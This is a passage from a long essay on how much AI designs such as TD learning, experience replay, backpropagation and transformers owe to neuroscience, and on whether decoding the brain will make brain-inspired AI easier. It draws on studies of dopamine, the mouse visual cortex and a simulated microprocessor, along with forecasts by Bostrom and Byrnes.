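The buzzer's value rises before the dog has eaten, and with enough repetitions it will approach 9. Psychologists had long known of a similar effect, second-order conditioning, in which an animal learns to respond to a signal that predicts another signal.

Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, who developed much of the theory, wanted both to explain how animals learn and to build machines that learn. Hassabis and colleagues therefore describe temporal-difference (TD) learning as inseparable from research on animal behaviour. Gershman replies that Sutton and Barto's 1981 paper on conditioning and their 1990 chapter relied on largely the same experiments, but only the chapter used TD learning. In between, Sutton had worked out its logic by analysing the engineering problem. Gershman argues that if the experiments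 had been enough to suggest the algorithm, Sutton and Barto would have found it in 1981.

This shows that the experiments weren't sufficient, but they may still have helped by giving Sutton and Barto a puzzle that earlier rules could not solve. The evidence the two used was mostly about behaviour. *Counterfactual Reasoning as the Missing Link Between Statistical AI and Human Cognition* also points to roots in control theory and dynamic programming, a mathematical method for planning sequences of decisions.

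### The match with dopamine

Wolfram Schultz and colleagues later recorded dopamine neurons in monkeys that received drops of juice. At first the neurons spiked when juice arrived unexpectedly. After the monkeys had learned that a signal predicted the juice, the neurons spiked at the signal and hardly responded to the juice. If the juice failed to come, the neurons fired less than usual at the moment it was due.

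*Dopamine and temporal difference learning* (Dabney and Kurth-Nelson, 2020) recounts how, in the mid-1990s, researchers who knew both neuroscience and AI noticed that the dopamine pattern resembled the prediction error in temporal difference (TD) learning. This error is the reward received plus the value of what is expected next, minus the value previously expected. Suppose the juice is worth 10, the monkey fully expects it, and nothing follows it. If the juice arrives, the error is 10 + 0 − 10 = 0. If it doesn't, the error is 0 + 0 − 10 = −10. An unexpected signal that the monkey values at 9 produces a positive error. The algorithm explained recordings that had puzzled neuroscientists for years.

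AI later supplied a more detailed hypothesis. Ordinary TD learning predicts only the average reward. If a reward is equally likely to be 0 or 10, it learns to expect 5, which never happens. Distributional TD uses many predictors that weigh good and bad surprises differently. If one predictor counts positive errors three times as heavily as negative ones, its prediction *V* settles where the two balance:

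3 × (10 − *V*) = *V*, so *V* = 7.5

If a reward is equally likely to be 0 or 10, a predictor that counts negative errors three times as heavily as positive ones settles at 2.5. Many predictors with different weightings together describe the whole range of likely rewards. Engineers adopted this method, called distributional reinforcement learning, because it worked, and it can at least double the performance of deep reinforcement learning.

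*A distributional code for value in dopamine-based reinforcement learning* (Dabney, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2020) tested whether the brain does something similar, using recordings of dopamine neurons in mice that received between 0.1 and 20 microlitres of liquid, chosen at random from seven amounts. If every neuron used the same average prediction, all of them should switch at about the same amount from signalling that the reward was worse than predicted to signalling that it was better. But when the mice received 5 microlitres, 13 of 40 neurons fired significantly above their usual rate and 10 fired significantly below it.

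Random variation could not easily explain the differences between neurons' switching points, the reward sizes at which their responses changed from negative to positive. A neuron's switching point in one half of the trials predicted its switching point in the other half, with a correlation of 0.58. In the mouse with the most recorded neurons, 6 of 16 neurons responded positively to a 5-microlitre reward and 5 responded negatively. The neurons that amplified good surprises also had higher switching points, as distributional TD predicts.

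In a separate task, smells signalled a 10, 50 or 90 per cent chance of a reward. Of 31 neurons, ten had significantly optimistic responses to the 50 per cent smell and nine had significantly pessimistic ones. Chance alone would produce about three across both groups.

These results are good evidence for varied predictions in the dopamine system, but the recordings alone don't show that the brain learns from those predictions. Later experiments have tested that link more directly. In *VTA dopamine neuron activity produces spatially organized value representations* (2025), Pan-Vazquez, Zimmerman and colleagues rewarded mice by stimulating their dopamine neurons with light, and found that this was enough to create value-related signals in downstream neurons.

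Other findings complicate the match between dopamine signals and TD learning. In *Distributional coding of associative learning in discrete populations of midbrain dopamine neurons*, Avvisati, Kaufmann and colleagues (2024) report that groups of dopamine neurons differ in how they represent both reward and behaviour. Some dopamine signals also rise steadily as a predictable reward approaches, while others respond only to the cue. In *Striatal Gradient in Value-Decay Explains Regional Differences in Dopamine Patterns*, Kato and Morita (2025) propose that learned values fade at different rates in different regions. The brain may therefore use several variants of TD learning, and engineers cannot identify the best one just by studying the brain.

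### Experience replay

In 2015 DeepMind published an agent, DQN, that learned to play Atari games from the pixels on the screen. It stored its experiences and trained on random samples of them. Successive moments in a game are very similar, so training on them in order can make a network overwrite what it learned earlier. Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions* reports that disabling this replay of stored experiences caused a "severe deterioration in performance".

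Hassabis and colleagues write that theories of memory in the mammalian brain directly inspired experience replay. According to a prominent theory from 1995, the hippocampus stores an experience after a single exposure, and the cortex then learns from it gradually. During sleep and rest, neurons repeat patterns of activity from earlier experiences, which may let the cortex learn new things without losing old ones.

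But experience replay was already more than twenty years old. Lin (1991), in *Self-Improvement Based on Reinforcement Learning, Planning and Teaching*, tested it as a way to speed up learning. Lin (1992), in *Self-Improving Reactive Agents Based On Reinforcement Learning, Planning and Teaching*, argued that existing methods were wasteful because they used each experience once and threw it away, even though some experiences are rare and others do harm, such as damaging a robot. His program stored each situation, action, next situation and reward, and fed them to the learning algorithm again.

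Lin also noted that replay can work better in reverse. Suppose a robot takes three steps to reach a reward, and it starts with a value of zero for every situation. If it replays the steps in order, only the last situation gains value on the first pass, and the first situation doesn't gain value until the third. If it replays them backwards, one pass is enough. Engineers had found a use for reverse replay before David Foster and Matthew Wilson reported in 2006 that neurons in the rat hippocampus replay recent routes in reverse when the rat pauses after a run.

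Theories of temporary storage in the hippocampus go back at least to 1971, so they could have influenced Lin, but the reasons he gave for replay concern wasted data. DeepMind's researchers, several of whom had trained in neuroscience, may well have chosen replay because they knew about the hippocampus. If so, their knowledge of the brain encouraged them to use an existing method.

Hassabis and colleagues also cite elastic weight consolidation, a 2017 method with a closer link to recent biology. When mice learn a task, some of the tiny bumps on dendrites that hold synapses grow larger and stay larger while the mice learn other things. If experimenters reverse the growth, the mice forget the task. Elastic weight consolidation similarly slows changes to the parameters that matter most for earlier tasks. The findings in mice suggested protecting some connections, but engineers still had to work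 out how to calculate which ones.

### Backpropagation and the transformer

Backpropagation, one of the most important parts of current AI, owes little to discoveries about the brain. It applies the chain rule of calculus to a network with many layers. Paul Werbos described its use for neural networks in 1974, and David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made it widely known in 1986. Hassabis and colleagues point out that neuroscientists and cognitive scientists were the first to appreciate what it meant for intelligence. Backpropagation therefore owes something to people interested in the mind, but it did not come from recordings of neurons.

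Many neuroscientists doubt that the brain could use backpropagation. Suppose neuron A connects to B, and B connects to C, whose output is too low by 2. If the connection from B to C has a strength of 0.5, backpropagation assigns B a correction of 0.5 × 2 = 1, so the synapse from A to B should change to make B more active. If the strength is −0.5, B should become less active instead. The right change at one synapse therefore depends on the strength of another synapse further along. A computer can look up that strength, but spikes travel from B to C, and neuroscientists know of no way for the brain to send the exact strength back.

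The brain might learn using an approximation of backpropagation. In 2016 Timothy Lillicrap and colleagues showed that a network can learn even if the corrections travel back through random, fixed connections, because the forward connections gradually adjust to suit them. In 2018 Sergey Bartunov and colleagues found that this and similar methods did much worse than backpropagation on large sets of photographs. This result counts against the methods they tested, but the brain may use better ones.

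Researchers have also begun to address the dispute with experiments. In a 2023 preprint, Valerio Francioni and colleagues trained mice to control an image on a screen by changing the activity of a few chosen neurons. Signals in the neurons' dendrites carried information about errors, and their sign depended on whether a neuron's activity helped or hurt performance. This is evidence that the brain can tailor corrections to individual neurons, as backpropagation does. But other learning methods also do this, so the result does not show which method the brain uses.

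The transformer, the design behind most language models, relies on an operation called attention. For each word, the model calculates how relevant the other available words are and mixes in information from each in proportion to its relevance. In "the cat drank its milk", the word "its" might take most of its information from "cat". Dzmitry Bahdanau and colleagues introduced an early form in 2014 so that a translation program could look back at the relevant part of a sentence. Bahdanau later recalled thinking of how his gaze moved between two texts during translation exercises at school.

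Zador and colleagues describe attention-based networks as loosely inspired by attention in the brain, while *Counterfactual Reasoning as the Missing Link Between Statistical AI and Human Cognition* denies that engineers derived the transformer's attention mechanism from brain circuits. Both claims can be true, because an everyday idea of attention is enough to suggest the mechanism.

In another respect, the transformer moved away from biology. Earlier language networks were recurrent, meaning they fed their own activity back into themselves, as brains do. The transformer, introduced in 2017, dropped recurrence, partly so that computers could process all the words in a training text at once. Transformers have since matched convolutional networks at classifying images when given enough data, even though they have much less of the structure borrowed from the visual cortex. That structure seems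 to reduce how much data a network needs, but it is not essential.

### How to tell inspiration from hindsight

Gershman's broader objection is that nobody can extract a computational principle from the brain just by looking, because one needs a theory to know which details matter. Neuroscientists took many of their theories from other fields, including information theory from engineering and models of memory from statistical physics. Gershman prefers to look for convergence, in which engineers propose an algorithm and neuroscientists then find evidence of it in the brain.

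Hassabis and colleagues also value this kind of confirmation, so the disagreement is about how often findings about the brain came before the designs. A resemblance between a design and the brain can't settle that. Evidence from the time would help most, including the dates of the discoveries, the reasons given in the first papers, and any notebooks or letters. If a design included an odd detail of the brain that had no engineering reason to be there, that would also be evidence of inspiration.

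Later accounts of a method's origins are less reliable. Hassabis and colleagues, for example, attribute dropout, a training method that randomly switches off some of a network's units, to the random spiking of real neurons. But Nitish Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues, who developed dropout, cited a theory about sexual reproduction as a motivation in a 2014 paper. Genes that must work with a random set of other genes cannot depend on particular ones, and the same is true of units trained with dropout.

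| Design | Engineering work | Related research on brains or behaviour | Most likely relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial neuron | 1943 | All-or-none spikes, by the 1920s | Inspiration |
| Convolutional network | 1980 and 1989 | Recordings from visual cortex, from 1959 | Inspiration, with a major departure |
| TD learning | 1988 | Conditioning experiments, decades earlier; dopamine match, 1990s | Inspiration from behaviour, then convergence |
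| Experience replay | 1991 | Recordings of replay in rats, mostly 1990s | Independent discovery, perhaps encouraged later |
| Distributional TD | 2017 | Dopamine neurons in mice, 2020 | Convergence |
| Transformer | 2017 | Studies of attention, decades earlier | Loose analogy |

The table supports Gershman on most of the later designs, and Zador and colleagues concede that AI's guidance from neuroscience often comes from decades-old findings. But the two clearest cases of inspiration, the artificial neuron and the convolutional network, were the basis for much of what followed. AI therefore appears to owe the brain little by a simple count of designs, but more if they are weighted by importance.

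An idea's origin in the brain also doesn't show that it helps AI. As with the fly controllers, researchers can test this by removing or replacing the borrowed feature and training again with the same effort. The fair comparison depends on the goal. Gershman, for instance, thinks biology may be a useful guide to saving energy. According to Zador and colleagues, training the language model GPT-3 took over 1,000 megawatt-hours, enough to run a 20-watt brain for about 5,700 years. Gershman once suggested that a new Harvard institute for brain-inspired AI limit its computing power to the wattage of a light bulb, but the institute did not do so.

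### Recent gains and their baselines

Some recent systems have beaten a baseline by using a feature taken from the brain. FlyGM, the controller for a simulated fly, steered better with the fly's real wiring than with a rewired version, though the task was to control a fly's own body. In 2025 Spyridon Chavlis and Panayiota Poirazi tested a more general idea in *Nature Communications*. They gave artificial neurons branches like dendrites, and each branch received only some of the inputs. On several sets of small images, their networks matched or beat conventional fully connected networks while using far fewer parameters. That baseline was weak, however, because engineers rarely use fully connected networks for images.

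Guan Wang and colleagues released the Hierarchical Reasoning Model in June 2025. It has a slow module and a fast module, based on the idea that some brain regions work slowly and guide faster ones. With only 27 million parameters, it scored 40 per cent on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles, compared with 34.5 per cent for OpenAI's much larger o3-mini.

ARC Prize, the organisation behind the puzzles, then tested which parts of the model mattered. The model scored 32 per cent on puzzles that ARC Prize had kept private. When ARC Prize replaced the two modules with an ordinary transformer of the same size, the score fell by only about five percentage points. Most of the gain came from a loop that repeatedly revised the model's answer. This is a kind of recurrence, which brains also use, but it is not the hierarchy that Wang and colleagues had borrowed. In October 2025 Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau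 of Samsung kept the repeated revision, replaced the two modules with a single tiny network, and dropped the biological justification. Her model had about a quarter as many parameters and scored 45 per cent.

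## Whether decoding the brain makes brain-inspired AI easier over time

The designs AI has taken from the brain so far depended on what neuroscientists knew at the time, and neuroscientists will know more later. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argued that brain-inspired AI therefore becomes more likely to succeed over time.

### Why the probability rises without giving a date

His argument relies on three premises. The first is that knowledge of the brain accumulates as instruments improve. The second is that the brain has a limited number of basic mechanisms, perhaps very few, so researchers who keep discovering them will eventually know them all. The third is that the same mechanisms would produce intelligence in a computer, even without most of the surrounding biological detail. If all three are true, and no disaster or ban stops the research, somebody will one day know enough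 to build a machine that works on the brain's principles.

A small calculation shows why this gives no date. Suppose three mechanisms are still unknown, and researchers have a chance *p* of discovering each one in any given year. The probability that they know all three after *t* years is

[1 − (1 − *p*)*ᵗ*]³

| Yearly chance of discovering each mechanism | Probability of knowing all three after 20 years | After 100 years | Years until the probability is 50 per cent |
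|---|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 68 per cent | Over 99.9 per cent | 15 |
| 2 per cent | 4 per cent | 65 per cent | 78 |
| 0.2 per cent | Under 0.01 per cent | 0.6 per cent | About 790 |

The probability rises in every row, but it reaches 50 per cent after 15 years in one and after nearly eight centuries in another. Choosing a row requires knowing how many discoveries are still missing and how fast they will come.

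The rise in probability is close to a truism, because people are always at least as likely to have discovered something by 2100 as by 2050. The premises matter because they imply that the probability eventually approaches 100 per cent. Someone who thinks there is a one-in-five chance that the brain has no manageable set of mechanisms should instead expect the probability to level off near 80 per cent.

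In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) made a "wild guess" that neuroscientists would know enough about the brain's basic principles by 2012. He pointed out that computational neuroscience had hardly existed 15 years earlier and that better instruments were on the way. Neuroscientists got the better instruments but did not learn enough about the principles by that date. In 2014, he wrote in The Conversation's *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen* that there were perhaps "a few more basic principles" left to discover, and gave no date.

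### Neuroscience methods applied to a microprocessor

Researchers can collect more data about the brain without learning how it works. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested whether common neuroscience methods can turn data into understanding by applying them to a system that engineers already understood completely. They chose the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. The Visual6502 group had photographed a nearly identical chip through a microscope and mapped its 3,510 transistors accurately enough for a simulation to run the original games.

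With this simulation, Jonas and Kording could record every transistor at once, remove any one of them and repeat an experiment exactly, which no neuroscientist can do with a human brain. In place of animal behaviours, they used the start of the games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

They also knew what a good explanation of the processor would look like, but none of the methods recovered it. The processor fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out, for example by adding two numbers held in small stores called registers. The circuit that adds consists of logic gates, each made of a few transistors.

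| Method | What it found | Why that fell short |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting transistors by their connections | Several apparent types | The chip has only one physical type |
| Removing transistors one at a time | 1,560 stopped every game, 1,565 made no difference, and some stopped a single game | No transistor is specialised for one game |
| Comparing activity with the brightness of the latest pixel | A few transistors with a strong preference | The five examples had no direct connection with brightness |
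| Averaging activity over regions of the chip | Rhythms like those in brain recordings | They were by-products of the computation |
| Testing whether one region's activity helps predict another's | Some real influences between circuits | It missed others that any engineer would expect |
| Reducing all the activity to six patterns | The chip's clock and its signal for reading or writing memory | It did not show how the chip processes instructions |

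The removal experiment shows how a correct result can mislead. Suppose a transistor helps carry a 1 when the chip adds two numbers, and only Donkey Kong needs that step while starting up. Removing the transistor stops only Donkey Kong, so the transistor seems specific to that game. Jonas and Kording thought such experiments would be more informative if the chip could perform a single operation repeatedly, but it's very hard to make an animal use only one function of its brain.

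Jonas and Kording warned against generalising too freely from a chip to a brain. Neurons are noisier, slower and far more varied than transistors, and they work in parallel on a much larger scale. The study also used standard methods in a simple way, and newer ones might do better. Still, most of the differences between chips and brains make the chip easier to study, so Jonas and Kording saw little reason to expect the same methods to work better on brains.

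The engineers who can explain the chip already know what registers and adders are. Stanford's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* notes that nobody knows what the brain's modules are, or whether it has a comparable hierarchy. *Neuroscience Needs Behavior* calls the microprocessor result sobering and questions whether examining the processor is the best way to discover the processes behind behaviour.

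The experiment counts against the idea that more data automatically brings more understanding. It may still be possible to understand the brain, because people can also propose theories and test them. But Jonas and Kording noted that guessing and testing may never find the right model unless the brain is fairly simple. New theories are also harder to forecast than better microscopes, which is another reason Bostrom's argument gives no date.

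Artificial neural networks are a closer comparison to the brain than a chip is, because they also acquire their abilities by learning. Researchers can inspect every part of them. In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced some of the steps by which one of the company's language models produced its answers. They found that when the model wrote a rhyming couplet, it often selected a rhyme before starting the second line. But they estimated that their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Researchers can therefore understand some of how a learned network works, but this is hard even when they can inspect all of it.

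### A mouse's visual cortex and a model that predicts it

In *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex*, the MICrONS Consortium (2025) recorded about 75,000 neurons in an awake mouse as it watched natural and artificial videos, then mapped the wiring of a cubic millimetre of its visual cortex. The team could therefore match many of the recorded neurons to their positions in the wiring. According to MICrONS Explorer's *Cortical mm3*, the sample is 400 times larger than the project's previous release and is the first such reconstruction of a mammalian circuit to cover several functional areas, in this case the primary visual cortex and three neighbouring areas.

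In a 2025 *Nature* paper, Eric Wang and colleagues used related recordings to train a model of the mouse visual cortex. The training data covered more than 900 minutes of activity in eight mice watching film clips. One part of the model estimates what the mouse sees from the position of its eye, and another accounts for whether the mouse is running and how wide its pupils are. A large artificial neural network, shared by all the mice, then extracts features from the video. A small set of numbers for each neuron converts those features into that neuron's predicted response.

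Most of the model is the same for every mouse, so researchers can adapt it to a new mouse with much less data than they would need to train one from scratch. The model predicted responses to new videos and to kinds of images absent from its training data, such as moving dots and noise patterns. Wang and colleagues could also use the parameters it had learned for individual neurons in the MICrONS mouse to predict something about each cell's type and connections, although the model had not been trained on anatomical data.

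A model like this lets researchers try thousands of experiments on a computer and then check the most interesting ones in an animal. In 2019, Edgar Walker and colleagues used an earlier model to design the image that should excite each neuron most. The mice's neurons responded more strongly to these images than to the simple striped patches that textbooks describe as their preferred input. The images were also more complex than the patches, so the model helped researchers correct an existing theory.

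But a model that predicts a neuron's activity doesn't necessarily explain it. People in London had a table for predicting high tide at London Bridge in the thirteenth century, four hundred years before Newton explained tides by gravity. Nobody fully understands the mouse model's artificial network or the biological network it stands in for, though the artificial one is much easier to study. Jonas and Kording's methods could not explain a microprocessor even with a simulation that reproduced the real chip almost perfectly, and the mouse model is less faithful to the original than that simulation was. A trained network can also match an animal's output through a different mechanism, as the digital sphinx showed with walking.

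Researchers have found at least one general pattern in the MICrONS data. *Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex* (2025) reports that neurons with similar responses preferentially connect to each other, both within and between brain areas. The researchers also trained artificial networks on a simple classification task, and these developed a similar pattern without anyone building it in. Removing connections between similar units harmed performance more than removing random connections. This is good evidence that the pattern is useful, but engineers gain little from a principle that their networks already develop during training.

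The recordings also give little evidence of how the mouse's cortex came to respond as it does. They cover a short part of an adult animal's life, and the wiring map shows a single moment. An engineer who wants to build a better learner needs to know how the connections change with experience, which is much harder to observe.

### Decoding the learning algorithm without the wiring

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes thinks engineers could build human-level AI from the brain's learning algorithms alone. In *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (2022), he argued that most of the brain starts life with little useful knowledge and learns nearly everything it later knows. If so, an adult's wiring is mostly the result of learning, and engineers don't need to decode it.

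A chess-playing neural network may have millions of trained parameters, most of which nobody can explain. But a programmer with the much shorter training program can run it to get another strong player with different parameters. Similarly, someone who knew how the brain learns could let a machine learn from its own experience, without copying anyone's synapses.

Byrnes divides the brain into two systems. He estimates that the learning system, which includes the cortex and cerebellum, makes up about 96 per cent of the brain's volume. The rest, mainly the brainstem and hypothalamus, contains innate circuits for things like hunger, pain and social feeling. These circuits determine much of what a person wants. Byrnes thinks engineers could build a capable machine without copying them, but it might then lack anything like human kindness.

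Bostrom's 1998 paper gave several reasons for thinking that the brain's learning system is fairly simple. The cortex looks much the same in different regions and even in different species. When experimenters redirected visual signals to the auditory cortex of newborn ferrets, that cortex became sensitive to visual features. People who have been blind from an early age use their visual cortex to read Braille. Bostrom suggested that the human brain might use as few as two or three learning rules. But he noted that when people lose the hippocampus, no other region takes over and they can no longer learn new facts.

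Later counts of cell types fit this division only roughly. In 2023, Kimberly Siletti and colleagues used gene activity to identify more than 3,000 types of cell in the human brain, and found much of the variety in the brainstem and other older regions. We would expect this if the complicated innate circuits are in those regions and the cortex is more uniform. But the cortex has many types too, and nobody knows how many of them matter for learning.

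The main objection is Zador's view that the genome builds much of an animal's behaviour into its wiring, which means the starting wiring must contain a lot of information. Byrnes can answer that the innate circuits control such behaviour, and that the abilities that distinguish humans, such as physics and programming, are too recent to be innate. But the cortex may still need a particular starting layout to learn these abilities efficiently. Engineers would then have to decode some wiring rules too, though still far less than a whole connectome.

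Byrnes's approach greatly reduces how much of the brain researchers must decode, but what remains may be the hardest part. Neuroscientists still disagree about whether the brain uses anything like backpropagation. To settle such questions, they need to follow many synapses in a living animal for hours or days while recording the activity that changes them.

### Sutton's case for computation over built-in knowledge

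Even if researchers decode the brain's principles, engineers may not need them. In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, Richard Sutton, who helped develop temporal-difference learning, argued that AI researchers repeatedly make the mistake of building their own understanding of a problem into a program. This helps at first, but as computation becomes cheaper, a general method that makes better use of it overtakes the program.

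Chess was one of Sutton's examples. Many researchers had tried to give programs a human understanding of the game, but the machine that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied mainly on searching a massive number of possible moves. Sutton described similar changes in Go, speech recognition and computer vision. He thought search and learning were the two methods that keep improving as computation increases.

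In his 1998 forecast, Bostrom wrote that backpropagation worked for networks of up to a few thousand neurons but did not scale well, and he thought a more biologically realistic learning rule might scale better. Engineers have since used backpropagation to train networks with hundreds of billions of parameters, and no biologically realistic rule has matched it at that size.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton within days. He pointed out that people had designed convolutional networks to recognise an object wherever it appears in an image, so human knowledge had moved into the network's design rather than disappeared. He also objected that the successful methods needed far more data and energy than a person needs, and that growth in computing power was slowing.

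Sutton's argument is stronger against copying what a brain knows than against copying how it learns. He wrote that the contents of minds are hopelessly complex and that researchers should build in only the methods that can discover those contents, which is close to Byrnes's position. In a 2025 interview, Sutton said that anyone who understood a squirrel would be most of the way to understanding human intelligence. He also criticised language models for learning from human text instead of from their own experience. The history he describes is therefore compatible with borrowing another learning rule from the brain, as long as the rule's performance keeps improving with more computation.

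### What the brain still does with less data and energy

The main reason to study the brain's learning rules is their efficiency. The gap between the amount of data used to train language models and the amount a child learns from has widened since Llama 3. Alibaba trained its Qwen3 language models, released in 2025, on about 36 trillion words and parts of words, at least 360,000 times as many as a child hears by age 13.

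Yann LeCun has objected that counting words leaves out most of what a child takes in. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the two optic nerves have about two million fibres in total and each fibre carries one byte a second, the child has received about 10¹⁴ bytes through the eyes, roughly as much as the text used to train Qwen3. But children who are born blind learn to talk and reason with far less data. Visual input may explain part of the gap, but probably not most of it.

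Imitating children's experience has not yet closed the gap either. The BabyLM Challenge is a competition to train language models on no more than 100 million words. In the first round, in 2023, the best entry scored higher on the competition's language tests than some models trained on trillions of words, although those tests covered only a small part of what large models can do. Many teams gave their models easy text first and harder text later, as parents and schools do with children, but the organisers found that this mostly didn't help. The winning team used ordinary engineering to improve the network's design and training.

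The energy gap has two parts. Epoch AI estimated that training Grok 4 took about 310 million kilowatt-hours of electricity, or 1.1 × 10¹⁵ joules. A brain running on 20 watts for 10⁹ seconds, or 32 years, uses 2 × 10¹⁰ joules, about 56,000 times less. At Carlsmith's central figure for the brain, the training also took about 500 times as much computation, which leaves a factor of about 110 for the energy used per FLOP:

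500 times as much computation × about 110 times as much energy per FLOP ≈ 56,000 times as much energy

A better learning algorithm could reduce the factor of 500, but the factor of 110 depends on hardware. A principle that saves energy in neurons, such as signaling only when a spike occurs, may save little on chips built to multiply large tables of numbers. Both factors depend on Carlsmith's uncertain estimate, though their product does not.

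Developers also train a model once and then run many copies, so the gap is much smaller when a model is in use. Google reported in August 2025 that a typical text request to its Gemini app used 0.24 watt-hours, which is what a human brain uses in 43 seconds. Many people would need longer than that to write the same answer. Requests that keep a model working for hours use far more energy.

The need for data may therefore give developers a stronger reason to study the brain than the need for energy. Computation becomes cheaper over time, as Sutton's argument requires, but the supply of human writing grows slowly. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the usable stock of public text was about 300 trillion words and parts of words, only eight times what Qwen3 used, and that developers would exhaust it between 2026 and 2032 if trends continued. They could find a learning rule that gets more from each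 word, perhaps with help from neuroscience. They could also have models learn by trial and error in mathematics, programming and simulated worlds, which needs more computation but no new text. Developers have so far put much more effort into trial and error, which has worked well where a computer can check the results.

### Which kind of machine is likely to come first

In his article for The Conversation, Bostrom wrote that research on whole brain emulation would probably lead to brain-inspired AI before it could produce even a distorted copy of a human mind. An emulation needs nearly every part of the brain to work together, whereas a single discovery about learning or memory could improve an AI model immediately. Neuroscientists also publish their results, so AI developers can use each discovery as it appears.

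A brain emulation might instead run before anyone understood it, as the simulated microprocessor suggests. The Visual6502 group reproduced the chip from a map of its parts, and Jonas and Kording then failed to extract its principles from the working copy. But the group already knew how a transistor responds to its inputs. Nobody has equally good rules for neurons, and the least certain ones describe how synapses change with experience. An emulation would need those rules to learn, and anyone who discovered them would have much of what Byrnes thinks brain-inspired AI requires, without having to scan a human brain. Brain-inspired AI is therefore likely to come before brain emulation.

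The forecasts are consistent with this. Schons estimates that a human emulation will arrive in the late 2040s, but it could be delayed by 20 to 50 years. Byrnes guessed in 2025 that AI based on brain-like learning would probably arrive between 2030 and 2050, though he stressed that nobody knows.

AI developed without further help from neuroscience may arrive first. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023, and their combined forecast was a 50 per cent chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. Many forecasters now expect advanced AI sooner. AI developers have far more money than neuroscientists and can test a new idea in days or weeks, while a neuroscientist may need months to train animals and years to map their brains.

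Byrnes doubts that language models will get that far. He thinks they depend on patterns that people have already worked out and written down, whereas a person can spend years developing a new field and keep what they learn. Language models can complete increasingly long tasks, which is evidence against his view, but most of those tasks are in fields with plenty of examples and clear tests of success. His view would look much weaker if a model mastered an unfamiliar subject over several months, with little human help and little existing text to learn from.

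Part of this disagreement is about labels. Language models run on artificial neural networks, which descend from a 1943 model of the neuron, so their success could count as a late result of studying the brain. Bostrom's book allowed for such hybrids. He left open whether machine intelligence would be like fire, which people first mastered by copying natural fires, or like flight, which they achieved with an artificial mechanism.

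AI is also speeding up neuroscience in ways other than tracing neurons. Models such as the mouse one let researchers choose experiments more carefully. More capable AI could also propose theories, which the microprocessor study suggests may be scarcer than data. The slow laboratory work that Schons pointed to would still limit the gains.

If help in decoding the brain comes mainly from AI that is already close to human level, the resulting knowledge will come too late to provide the first route to such AI, though it could still make later machines cheaper to train. If AI progress stalls well short of human level, neuroscientists will have better tools than before, and decoding the brain's learning algorithm could restart progress.
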